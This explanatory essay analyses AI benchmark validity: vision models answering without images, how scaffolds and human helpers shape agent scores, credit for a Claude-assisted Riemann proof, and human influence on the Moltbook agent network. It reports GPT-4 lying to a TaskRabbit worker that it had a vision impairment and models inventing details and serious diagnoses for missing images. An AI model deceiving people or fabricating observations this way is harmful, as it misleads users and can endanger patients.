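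The models often gave no indication that the picture was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about non-existent images, they confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers asked one model to diagnose non-existent scans and photographs, it often named serious conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack. Such a diagnosis would be dangerous for a patient whose upload had failed, even if the model read real images well.

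A question's text can give away its answer by mentioning the patient's age and symptoms, or by offering wrong options that no doctor would consider. The habits of the people or programs that write the questions can also hint at the answer, and some questions may have been in the models' training data.

To test how well a model could score using only such clues, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't accept images. It had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest models have hundreds of billions. They trained it on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen before, it beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

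Unlike the small model, the radiologists had no chance to study over half a million questions from the same source. The result is strong evidence that the answers can be predicted by learning patterns in the questions. It is not evidence that radiologists read X-rays badly, and the small model would be useless for reading a patient's X-ray without a multiple-choice question.

Test designers already knew that some questions can be answered without the image. They often look for these by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks in this "guessing mode" and in "mirage mode", where the image is also missing but nobody tells the model. GPT-5.1 was more accurate in mirage mode on all three. On one benchmark, which covers 30 subjects, it did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects and worse in five.

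The researchers suggest that a model in mirage mode picks up patterns that it does not use when told to guess. They did not examine the model's internal workings, so the explanation may be simpler. For example, the instruction to guess may make the model more cautious or less thorough. Either way, a designer who checks a benchmark only by asking a model to guess will leave in some questions that the model could have answered without the picture.

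### Allowing for luck

The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. If a model answers 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly with images and 50 per cent without, its mirage score is 50 ÷ 70, or 71 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model beats chance by 45 points with images and 25 without. Without the images, it therefore keeps only 25 ÷ 45, or 56 per cent, of its gain over chance.

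The distortion is worst for weak models and for questions with few options. A model that got 30 per cent on the same test with images and 25 per cent without would have a mirage score of 83 per cent, although without images it did no better than chance. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, has only yes-or-no questions. A model that got 75 per cent with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 67 per cent. This may partly explain why the medical benchmarks looked so bad.

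Luck also affects B-Clean, the remedy that Asadi and colleagues propose. B-Clean runs every model under comparison without images, removes each question that any of them answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions. With three models and three benchmarks, this removed 74 to 77 per cent of the questions.

Some of those questions may have been removed because a model guessed correctly by chance, so the removals do not show that three-quarters of the questions can be answered without the images. If three programs each guessed at random on a four-option test, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent, of the questions, and B-Clean would remove them all. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the share removed by luck is probably lower, but it could still be large. Running each model several times without images, and removing only the questions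 it kept getting right, would discard fewer good questions.

B-Clean changed some conclusions. On the full version of MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, GPT-5.1 beat Gemini-2.5-Pro by 76.0 to 68.0 per cent. On the cleaned version, Gemini-2.5-Pro narrowly beat GPT-5.1, by 68.2 to 67.1 per cent. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are good only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

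### Whether the models can see

The models can still use images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise, and their own figures contain good evidence of it. After cleaning, MMMU-Pro had 428 questions left, none of which any of the three models had answered correctly without the image. With the images, the models got between 67 and 73 per cent of them right. Chance variation between runs might explain some of those correct answers, but not correct answers to two-thirds of the questions.

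The same figures also contradict one of the paper's broader statements, that every model's accuracy without images was greater than what the images added. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 758 of the 2,000 questions in a medical benchmark (38 per cent) without images, and 78 per cent with them. The images therefore added 40 points, slightly more than the 38 it scored without them.

On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, there is much less evidence that the models use the images. They scored only 15 to 23 per cent on the cleaned version, where random guessing among five options would give 20 per cent. But cleaning keeps the questions that all the models got wrong without images, so it may favour questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Low scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using the images.

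A high score without images does not show that a model ignores them when it has them. If the text and the image both point to the same answer, removing the image leaves the score unchanged, whichever one the model relied on. Similarly, a doctor who hears that a patient fell on an outstretched hand may expect a broken wrist but still look at the X-ray.

A better test would pair each question with two images that call for different answers. A model that ignored the images would tend to give the same answer both times and get at most one right. If credit required both answers to be correct, that model would score close to zero, however well it used clues in the text. The test would then measure whether the image affects the answer.

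Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside the models. They suggest there are two kinds. In one, the model answers from clues in the text without forming a picture. In the other, it builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Rewriting the questions would help with the first kind but perhaps not the second.

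To test this, they paired a model's answers to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image. One answer in each pair was "mirage-like", meaning that the model had given much the same answer without the image. The other came from a wording to which the model, without the image, had replied that it could not tell. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish the two kinds of answer. For one small model, the best probe was right 97 per cent of the time on the yes-or-no radiology benchmark and 71 per cent on a medical benchmark whose questions contain more text. A classifier given only the words of the answers did worse, so the probes were probably detecting more than a difference in wording.

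The difference between the benchmarks fits the idea of two kinds of mirage, but Ben-Levi and colleagues call that idea a hypothesis, and the evidence comes mainly from two models. Their labels are also uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an image may have ignored the image or may have used it to confirm what the text suggested. A probe trained on those labels can't separate the two cases. Researchers could better distinguish them by altering the internal activity the probe detects while the model processes a real image, then checking whether its answer starts or stops depending on the image.

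## Experiments that separate the model from its scaffold and its human helpers

Developers usually publish an AI agent's benchmark score under the model's name, but the model worked inside a scaffold that somebody else may have written, and sometimes a person helped it. So even when the agent earned its score fairly, the model can get credit for what the scaffold or the person did.

A scaffold can do a model's work in several ways. If its prompt lists the steps for handling a refund, whoever wrote the prompt did the planning. If the scaffold collects ten programs from the model and keeps the one that passes a set of tests, some of the selection came from the tests. A scaffold can also map a game so that the model doesn't have to work out where it is, or return each rejected answer to the model until a checker accepts one.

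ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple grid games whose rules players have to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying a person's moves, so the score would be the same with any model or none. The Foundation released it to show that a harness built with knowledge of those games can get full marks.

The harness in *Schema* (2026) leaves much more to the model. The model writes a program that predicts the effect of each move, and the harness checks the program against the moves made so far. In one game, a revision that improved predictions on the current level would have cut the program's agreement with earlier moves from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent. The final program, which had to pass the check, reproduced 99.6 per cent of those moves. Without the check, the model could have made its own program worse.

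### Two models and two scaffolds

An experimenter can find out what the model and the scaffold each contribute by running two models in two scaffolds and comparing all four combinations. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 30% |
| Newer model | 30% | 80% |

A company that replaces both its model and its scaffold gains 60 points. Replacing the model adds 10 of those points if the company does it first, and 50 if the company does it second. The model's share of the gain is therefore one-sixth or five-sixths, depending on the order of the changes.

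Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one part depends on the other. Its size here is

80 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 40 points.

Those 40 points appear only when the newer model runs in the elaborate scaffold, so "the model's share" of them is undefined. If the bottom right-hand corner held 40 per cent instead of 80, the interaction would be zero and each change would add 10 points, whichever came first. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each part's contribution over the possible orders and would give each part 30 points. This is a convention for sharing credit and adds no information about how the parts work, though it might be a fair way to split a bonus between two teams of engineers.

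Many published comparisons fill in only one row of the table, testing a single model in different harnesses. In *Continual Harness*, for example, one model scored 20.54 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at a cost of $774, while the same model in the Hermes harness scored 8.25 per cent for $5,674. The higher score cost less, so extra spending can't explain it. But testing one model can't show whether a stronger model would have gained as much from the change of harness.

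A harness can also appear well designed because it gives the model more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) controls for this by comparing harnesses that rewrite parts of themselves during the run with a fixed harness in which the agent keeps refining its answers. On ARC-AGI-3, the self-rewriting harnesses still had a clear advantage.

### Harness results on ARC-AGI-3

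The score for each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game depends on how many moves the agent needed compared with a typical successful human player:

level score = min(1.15, human moves ÷ agent's moves)².

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

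The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses aimed at three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

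These two examples support a weaker conclusion. Neither game was among the three the researchers targeted, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could understand the game well enough to play it, given a suitable strategy. The Foundation did not report how the Duke harness would have scored with a dummy model, so it is unclear how much of the 97.1 per cent depended on Opus.

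OpenAI found a large effect from a much smaller change, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them (compaction), the score rose to 38.3 per cent and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

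Such an improvement is hard to interpret because the score is squared. A model that solved the same levels in about 41 per cent fewer moves would nearly triple its score. But at least some of the gain came from solving more levels, since OpenAI shows one game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its harness, while no leading model had got past the first with the official one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a later model on a private set of games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

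| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the Provider Adapter. The second gain was small partly because a score of 98 leaves almost no room to improve, but someone who tested only with the Provider Adapter might have concluded that extra thinking was worthless. The Standard scores also did not rise steadily with effort, since the model got 35.2 per cent with reasoning turned off, twice its score at low effort.

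The model itself also mattered, and a better harness did not bring GPT-5.6 Sol up to the level of the newer GPT-6 Astra. Sol got 38.3 per cent on the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings, while Astra got 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness on the private games, which the Foundation designed to be harder.

### Which part of the harness mattered

OpenAI changed two settings and reported only their combined effect. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) breaks down the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses step by step, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

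| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, tells the model to keep notes | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, tells the model to keep notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no instruction about notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises old turns and returns the model's reasoning, no instruction about notes | 71.8 |

In order, the steps add 54 points, subtract 27 and add 36. Returning the model's reasoning therefore seems to account for 57 per cent of the total gap, but that figure depends on removing the notes first. The fourth row, which has reasoning instead of notes, differs from the second by less than 9 points, or 14 per cent of the gap. Notes and retained reasoning may serve much the same purpose, in which case a harness with one would gain little from adding the other. Lencevicius did not run a harness with both.

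The exact shares are unreliable because each average comes from one counted run per game, and scores can vary widely between runs. On one game, two runs of the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. Counting a different run of the third harness on that game would lower the share for reasoning from 57 to 35 per cent. Lencevicius also chose games with a large known gap. The results are reasonable evidence that summaries helped this model on these games, but they give little support for any particular percentage.

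A separate, much larger experiment by Lencevicius shows more clearly when a scaffold's memory matters. A model saw a fact early in a task and later had to pick it from ten options, after the harness had dropped the early messages. The model succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 when it could not, which is about what guessing would give. With the full history, it succeeded every time. A second company's model also succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up, but in none when it could not, because it declined to guess.

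### When the scaffold makes little difference

Programming agents can usually reopen a file they have forgotten, which may be why some studies find that a better memory adds little. Lencevicius cites 2026 work by Fan and others on coding agents, in which making deleted material recoverable did not improve accuracy. Makarov, an entrant in a competition based on ARC-AGI-3, added layers one at a time to an existing harness. Almost every version scored the same as the original harness or lower, with differences within the normal variation between runs.

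Makarov's harness already carried structured notes from turn to turn, so this does not contradict the large gap between harnesses with and without memory. The first useful memory may help enormously even if a fourth adds nothing. Normal variation could also hide a modest benefit.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found another part that made little difference, as one result of a far larger experiment. Their agents had four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and had access to published specialist models. The researchers varied five things:

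- how much the agent was told, from nothing extra to a full recipe for the task (four levels)
- whether it reasoned in words and kept that reasoning (three levels)
- how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer (four levels)
- how long it had, from 5 to 20 minutes (three levels)
- the size of the model, all from the Qwen family (three levels)

That makes 432 combinations. With five runs of each on four tasks, the main experiment had 8,640 runs. For the three tasks where the specialist was better than the agent's own model, the researchers scored each run by the share of the gap it closed:

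share closed = (agent's score − model alone) ÷ (specialist − model alone).

The information the agent received had the largest effect on all three tasks, shifting the average by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs. Model size shifted the average by only 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. Telling the agent to check its answer had the smallest effect on average.

This ranking depends on the range of each setting. The information ranged from nothing to a complete recipe, while even the smallest model was capable, with 35 billion parameters. Including a weaker model would have made model size look more important. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time had the largest effect instead.

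Extra time helped the largest model finish more often and score better. The smaller models also finished more often, but their average score fell, perhaps because they spent the time on a mistaken approach. An evaluator who tested only one model could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

Results differed so often between repeated runs that the result of a single comparison between two harnesses may be luck. In 42 per cent of combinations, the agent finished in some runs and not in others. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs of each combination, which is more than Lencevicius could run.

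In the fourth task, the model alone answered 96.7 per cent of a set of astronomy questions correctly and the specialist only 67.1 per cent. The agents built on the model used the specialist in 99.8 per cent of runs and averaged 68.5 per cent. An evaluator who took that average as the model's score would have underestimated what the model could do alone by 28 points. But the poor choice to use the specialist was made by the model, so some of the drop should be attributed to it.

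### Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon

Public comparisons of Claude and Gemini in 2025 involved different harnesses as well as different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game *Pokémon Blue* that May. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the eight gym leaders in the almost identical *Pokémon Red*. Many people took this as evidence that Gemini was the better player.

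Joel Zhang, an independent developer, ran the Gemini playthrough. His harness gave the model a text map of the places it had explored, built from the game's memory. The harness could also call on separate copies of Gemini instructed to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Claude had screenshots, some data from the game's memory and a file for notes, but no comparable map. Zhang warned viewers not to treat the two playthroughs as a benchmark, and he kept improving his harness during the first run.

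The comparison covers only two of the four combinations, Claude in Anthropic's harness and Gemini in Zhang's, so it can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Running Claude in Zhang's harness and Gemini in Anthropic's would have supplied the other two. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* using only the picture on the screen. A later model could therefore manage without the map, but we can't infer from this how much the map had helped Gemini.

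### Whether a scaffold's contribution should count

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its customers. ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction, and the company trains its models to work that way. A test that discards the reasoning measures a setup that few customers would choose. This is a strong argument for someone deciding whether to buy a product, because a buyer will use the model and its scaffold together.

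The ARC Prize Foundation instead wants to measure how well a model copes with a task that nobody prepared it for. People can improve a model's score by building their own understanding of the games into a harness, and the Foundation does not want to credit the model with that understanding. It also needs a common set-up to compare models from different companies. According to The Decoder, the Foundation replied to OpenAI that a standard approach without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

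Testing models with a common set-up can still favour one of them. If one company trained its model to rely on retained reasoning and another did not, removing the reasoning from both handicaps the first more. The Decoder noted a dispute over whether the official tests had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. But if each company chooses its own settings, it is hard to know whether a lead comes from the model or from the engineers' tuning.

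What counts as part of the model also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. A company can also run tools behind its interface without the tester seeing them. A score "without a harness" therefore measures whatever the company runs behind that interface. Only someone who can run the model's files directly can be sure that they are testing the model alone.

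Both kinds of score are useful if the publisher says which is which. Showing that a product can do a task requires testing the product as sold. Showing that one model is better than another requires a fixed, disclosed scaffold, preferably more than one, because a single scaffold may happen to suit one model. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both of its harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's headline score of 99.9 per cent, its best with the Provider Adapter, is accurate, but it measures the combined performance of the model and that harness.

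### Human prompting as hidden help

A human helper's role is harder to disclose fully than a scaffold's, because nobody can rerun the person. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described the model getting a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. In many retellings, the model decided by itself to hire a person and deceive them.

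The experimenters, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, did much of the work. OpenAI's report mentions that they prompted the model to reason out loud. According to the Center's fuller account, a researcher also directed GPT-4 to TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, since the model could not browse. The model still wrote the false excuse and deserves the blame for that. But the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have planned and carried out the hiring alone.

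The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that someone who knows the right answer and keeps prompting until the model gives it is steering the model, perhaps without meaning to, much as Clever Hans's questioners steered the horse. In his view, that person deserves the credit for the answer.

A program that picks answers at random, without repeating any, will always find the right one of four options if someone says "no, try again" after each wrong choice. The person's replies supply all the information about which option is right. With open questions, each "no" rules out far less, though a hint such as "check the third step" may reveal a great deal.

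Kambhampati's objection is strongest when the helper already knows the answer. A program that checks whether code runs, or whether a timetable has clashes, also works on new problems. It can stay in place when the system goes into use, so the model and the checker can share the credit. Kambhampati himself favours pairing language models with such reliable checkers.

Wiedmann and colleagues gave some agents a tool that scored their current work against the reference solution. The tool raised scores on every task for both models they tried. Agents used it to search their way towards the answer in only 4.4 per cent of runs, and leaving those runs out barely changed the results. So the feedback mostly helped in other ways, possibly by alerting agents to mistakes they could then correct. Such a tool is not available for unsolved problems, which have no reference solution.

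### Credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers, had no known proof until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one found with the company's model Claude. No helper could have been steering Claude towards a known proof, but Alpöge could still have supplied the ideas that made this one possible.

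The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later because experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) compiling all 175,187 files and finding that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

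This shows that the theorem is proved, but not who found which step, because the checkers examine only the statement and the argument. They would accept the same file whether Alpöge or Claude had written every line, or both had copied it from someone else.

The main evidence about who did what is Alpöge's own account, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge had Claude work with him on how to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting. He then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

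Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. An older proof of a related result relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers, but each use of a construction called a theta lift can stand in for some of it. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge says that this line will make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there were tens of such moments.

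An account like this is useful but partial. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, which gives him a reason to praise it. But in praising it he gives up personal credit as a mathematician, and he admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the argument needed. He says Claude compiled his timeline of the work, which runs from 6 October to 16 November, so it is not an independent record. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI had announced, so some credit belongs outside the partnership.

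Anthropic described an earlier attempt that offers a rough comparison. Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but produced a new, related result as a by-product. Alpöge and a colleague examined that work afterwards. The failure is consistent with Alpöge's guidance having mattered later, but it is weak evidence because the model, the time available and the ideas already published may all have been different.

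If Claude would have failed without Alpöge's direction, and Alpöge would not have finished that autumn without Claude, then the credit can't be divided between them, just as the 40 points in the two-by-two table can't be divided. Historians could still trace individual ideas if Anthropic published the dated conversations, by checking whether the two starting ideas, the move to the real problem and the chain of lifts first appeared in Alpöge's messages or in Claude's.

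The proof itself is little help with this so far. Rubinstein is writing a readable guide to it with three AI systems, and by 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Until mathematicians can follow the argument, they will find it hard to judge which steps were difficult.

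## Field data on who was acting in networks of AI agents

Alpöge has at least described his part in the proof. On a social network for AI agents, thousands of people may have influenced what the agents posted, and few of them have said how. Researchers have had to use public records, especially the times of the posts, to work out who was acting.

The network was Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in late January 2026 and where only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Within days they were discussing their own consciousness and publishing manifestos against humanity. Some joined a religion called Crustafarianism, which had five tenets and 64 prophets. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

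### What Moltbook's database contained

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anybody could read and change Moltbook's database (*Hacking Moltbook*). The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could use a short program to register unlimited agents. People could also post in an agent's name with a simple web request, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an AI had written the text. The exposed keys let outsiders post as any agent, and the researchers proved that they could alter other people's posts by editing one. Moltbook secured the database within hours.

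The flaw shows that people could have written any given post, but not how often they did. The ratio of 88 to 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one person can own many agents that each run unattended. Most of the 1.5 million may never have done anything. For *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University collected the first two weeks of posts and some of the comments. Li found 55,932 accounts that had written something, fewer than 4 per cent of the registered total, and identified 18,651 owners, which suggests about three active agents per owner.

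An owner can type an agent's post by hand or tell the agent to write about a particular subject immediately. The owner can also write the agent's SOUL.md, a plain-text file that describes its personality, and then do nothing more. Moltbook's own instructions also suggested topics, such as something the agent had "helped your human with today". *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues from the SOUL.md files that the agents are more like programmable personas than independent actors.

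In the thin sense of agency, an agent did not produce a post that its owner typed, because the post would have been the same without the model. It did produce its other posts, even if a person chose the subject. Post times might reveal an owner who keeps stepping in, but not one who wrote a personality file once and never changed it.

### Ning Li's timing method

Li's method relies on an OpenClaw timer called the heartbeat, which wakes an agent at set intervals. Under Moltbook's original instructions, an agent woke every four hours or more, looked through recent posts, decided whether to write anything, and went dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that a person stepping in would make the timing irregular. Li left out comments because an agent can reply as soon as somebody mentions it.

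The coefficient of variation (CoV) measures how irregular the posting is:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval.

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical interval between posts lies from the mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CoV), which puts accounts that post hourly and accounts that post daily on the same scale. Li classified only accounts with at least five posts, labelling those with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those with a CoV above 1.0 human-influenced.

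| CoV | Li's reading | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Suppose an agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours. The mean is 4.2 hours and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the CoV is 0.4 ÷ 4.2, or about 0.1. Li's method correctly classifies this agent as autonomous.

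Now suppose the agent posts exactly every 4 hours, but Moltbook goes offline for 44 hours, as Li says it did at the start of February. The intervals are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours. The mean is 12 hours, the standard deviation is 16, and the CoV is 16 ÷ 12, or 1.33. The agent now counts as human-influenced, although nobody interfered with its posts.

Li removed intervals shorter than a second to get rid of duplicate posts, but describes no step that removes the outage. Even if the agent had kept posting every four hours for the full fourteen days, apart from the outage, its CoV would still have been 1.02.

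This error can affect only accounts that posted both before and after the outage. It is unclear how many of the 5,387 did, but Li's figures for shorter periods suggest that many may have. The autonomous share was 47.9 per cent from 3 to 6 February and 39.3 per cent from 7 to 10 February, both more than twice the share for the whole fortnight. Short periods also hide other long gaps, so the outage may not explain all of the difference.

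### Regular people and irregular machines

Agents can also post irregularly because their instructions have changed. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) traces changes to Moltbook's instruction files using archived copies. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's study, the recommended heartbeat went from every four hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that followed both versions would have changed its rhythm without its owner doing anything.

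An agent may also wake on time and decide not to post. If it posts on a fraction p of its wake-ups, independently each time, its CoV will be close to √(1 − p). The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups, so agents that post only when they have something to add are less likely to meet Li's threshold. The table applies the method to three invented accounts.

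| Account | CoV | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time | 0.71 | Unclear |
| An agent posts at ten intervals of four hours, then forty of 30 minutes | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
| A person types a post after breakfast, at intervals of 24, 23, 25, 24 and 24 hours | 0.03 | Autonomous |

Zerhoudi and colleagues found real accounts that were both irregular and plainly automated. Of the 100 most active accounts still running in early March, 99 had a CoV above 0.7. One of the 100 had performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. The study counted comments as well as posts, so it is not a direct check of Li's labels. The accounts also may not have been autonomous agents in Li's sense, because a simple script with no language model can produce rapid bursts.

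The accounts that Li labels autonomous do not fit the four-hour heartbeat very well either. They made a median of 11.3 posts a day, but a four-hour timer wakes an agent only six times. Some may have used the newer 30-minute schedule, and others may have been scripts.

### The outage as a test of the method

Li treats the outage as the main evidence that the method works. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login key. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent were irregular posters, against 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, as the method would predict.

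But every owner had to log their agent back in by hand, including those who had never told it what to post. The agents that returned in the first six hours therefore belonged to owners who were paying attention. Those owners may interfere more often, or they may just have been keen to get an autonomous agent running again.

The test is also partly circular. If an account posted both before the outage and soon afterwards, the outage appears in its record as a gap between posts, which raises its CoV. The early returners could therefore have looked irregular even if no owner had interfered. Li could remove this problem by calculating each account's CoV only from posts made before the outage.

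Some of the details are hard to reconcile. Li gives the overall share of irregular posters as 36.9 per cent in this test but 54.8 per cent in the main results. Li also attributes the high autonomous share after the restart to heartbeat agents that "required no manual reconfiguration", although Moltbook had cancelled all the keys. The start of the outage appears as both 31 January and 1 February. The later date gives an outage of 44 hours, as reported, while the earlier one gives 68. In the early hours of 1 February, Wiz's researchers were still discovering that they could edit posts, which also favours the later date.

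Li looked for other signs that people were directing the irregular accounts, such as more advertising or a different type of owner. Timing had almost no association with either the content of the posts or the owners' profiles (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both).

In a draft dated 7 February, Li wrote that the timing signal "converges with" indicators of content and ownership. In the later version, based on more than twice as many posts, Li interprets the lack of association as a sign that the indicators measure different things. That may be right, because the content check only looked for certain kinds of phrase. But if agreement between the signals would have supported the method, the lack of it should count somewhat against the method.

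Li acknowledges that the study has no sample of accounts whose controllers are known, and that errors may remain because the work took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools. It would help a great deal if researchers ran a small experiment with 40 agents on Moltbook, prompted half of them by hand at irregular times, and counted how many the method classified correctly.

### The origins of the religion and the manifestos

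Li used the same classification to argue that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. For six popular themes, Li found the earliest post containing certain keywords and checked the timing of its author's posts. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency posted irregularly. The first account to post against humanity fell in the unclear range, and Li could not classify the other two by timing.

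Li stresses that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account. That would often happen by chance. Only 15.3 per cent of classified accounts had that label, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴).

Li also argues that the themes became rarer after the outage, when agents could return only after their owners did. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent, a steeper drop than Crustafarianism's. A drop after the outage therefore does not reliably show that owners had been prompting a theme.

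In *Moltbook*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that the owner of the agent that founded the religion Crustafarianism said the founding happened "while I slept". Alexander suspected that people had helped the religion last, because agents at the time were much better at founding things than at continuing them. The timing of one public post cannot settle who was acting, but the owner's computer might hold records that would, such as the messages the agent received that night.

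Some of Li's evidence of human involvement is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together on hundreds of posts, so one operator or group probably controlled all four. Even so, a language model may have written the comments, which were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

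### The same posts as a spontaneous society

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) interpreted the early posts very differently. In *Agents in the Wild*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, they analysed 27,269 agents over nine days and concluded that the agents "spontaneously develop" governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

Zhang and colleagues detected these institutions by counting keywords. The governance category, for example, had 99,952 mentions. That is good evidence that agents wrote about governing, but not that any agent governed another. Alexander proposed a more useful test, whether the talk has effects elsewhere. For example, if a religion forbids its members to use software tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether they stop using them at work. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or only reproduced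 patterns from their training data.

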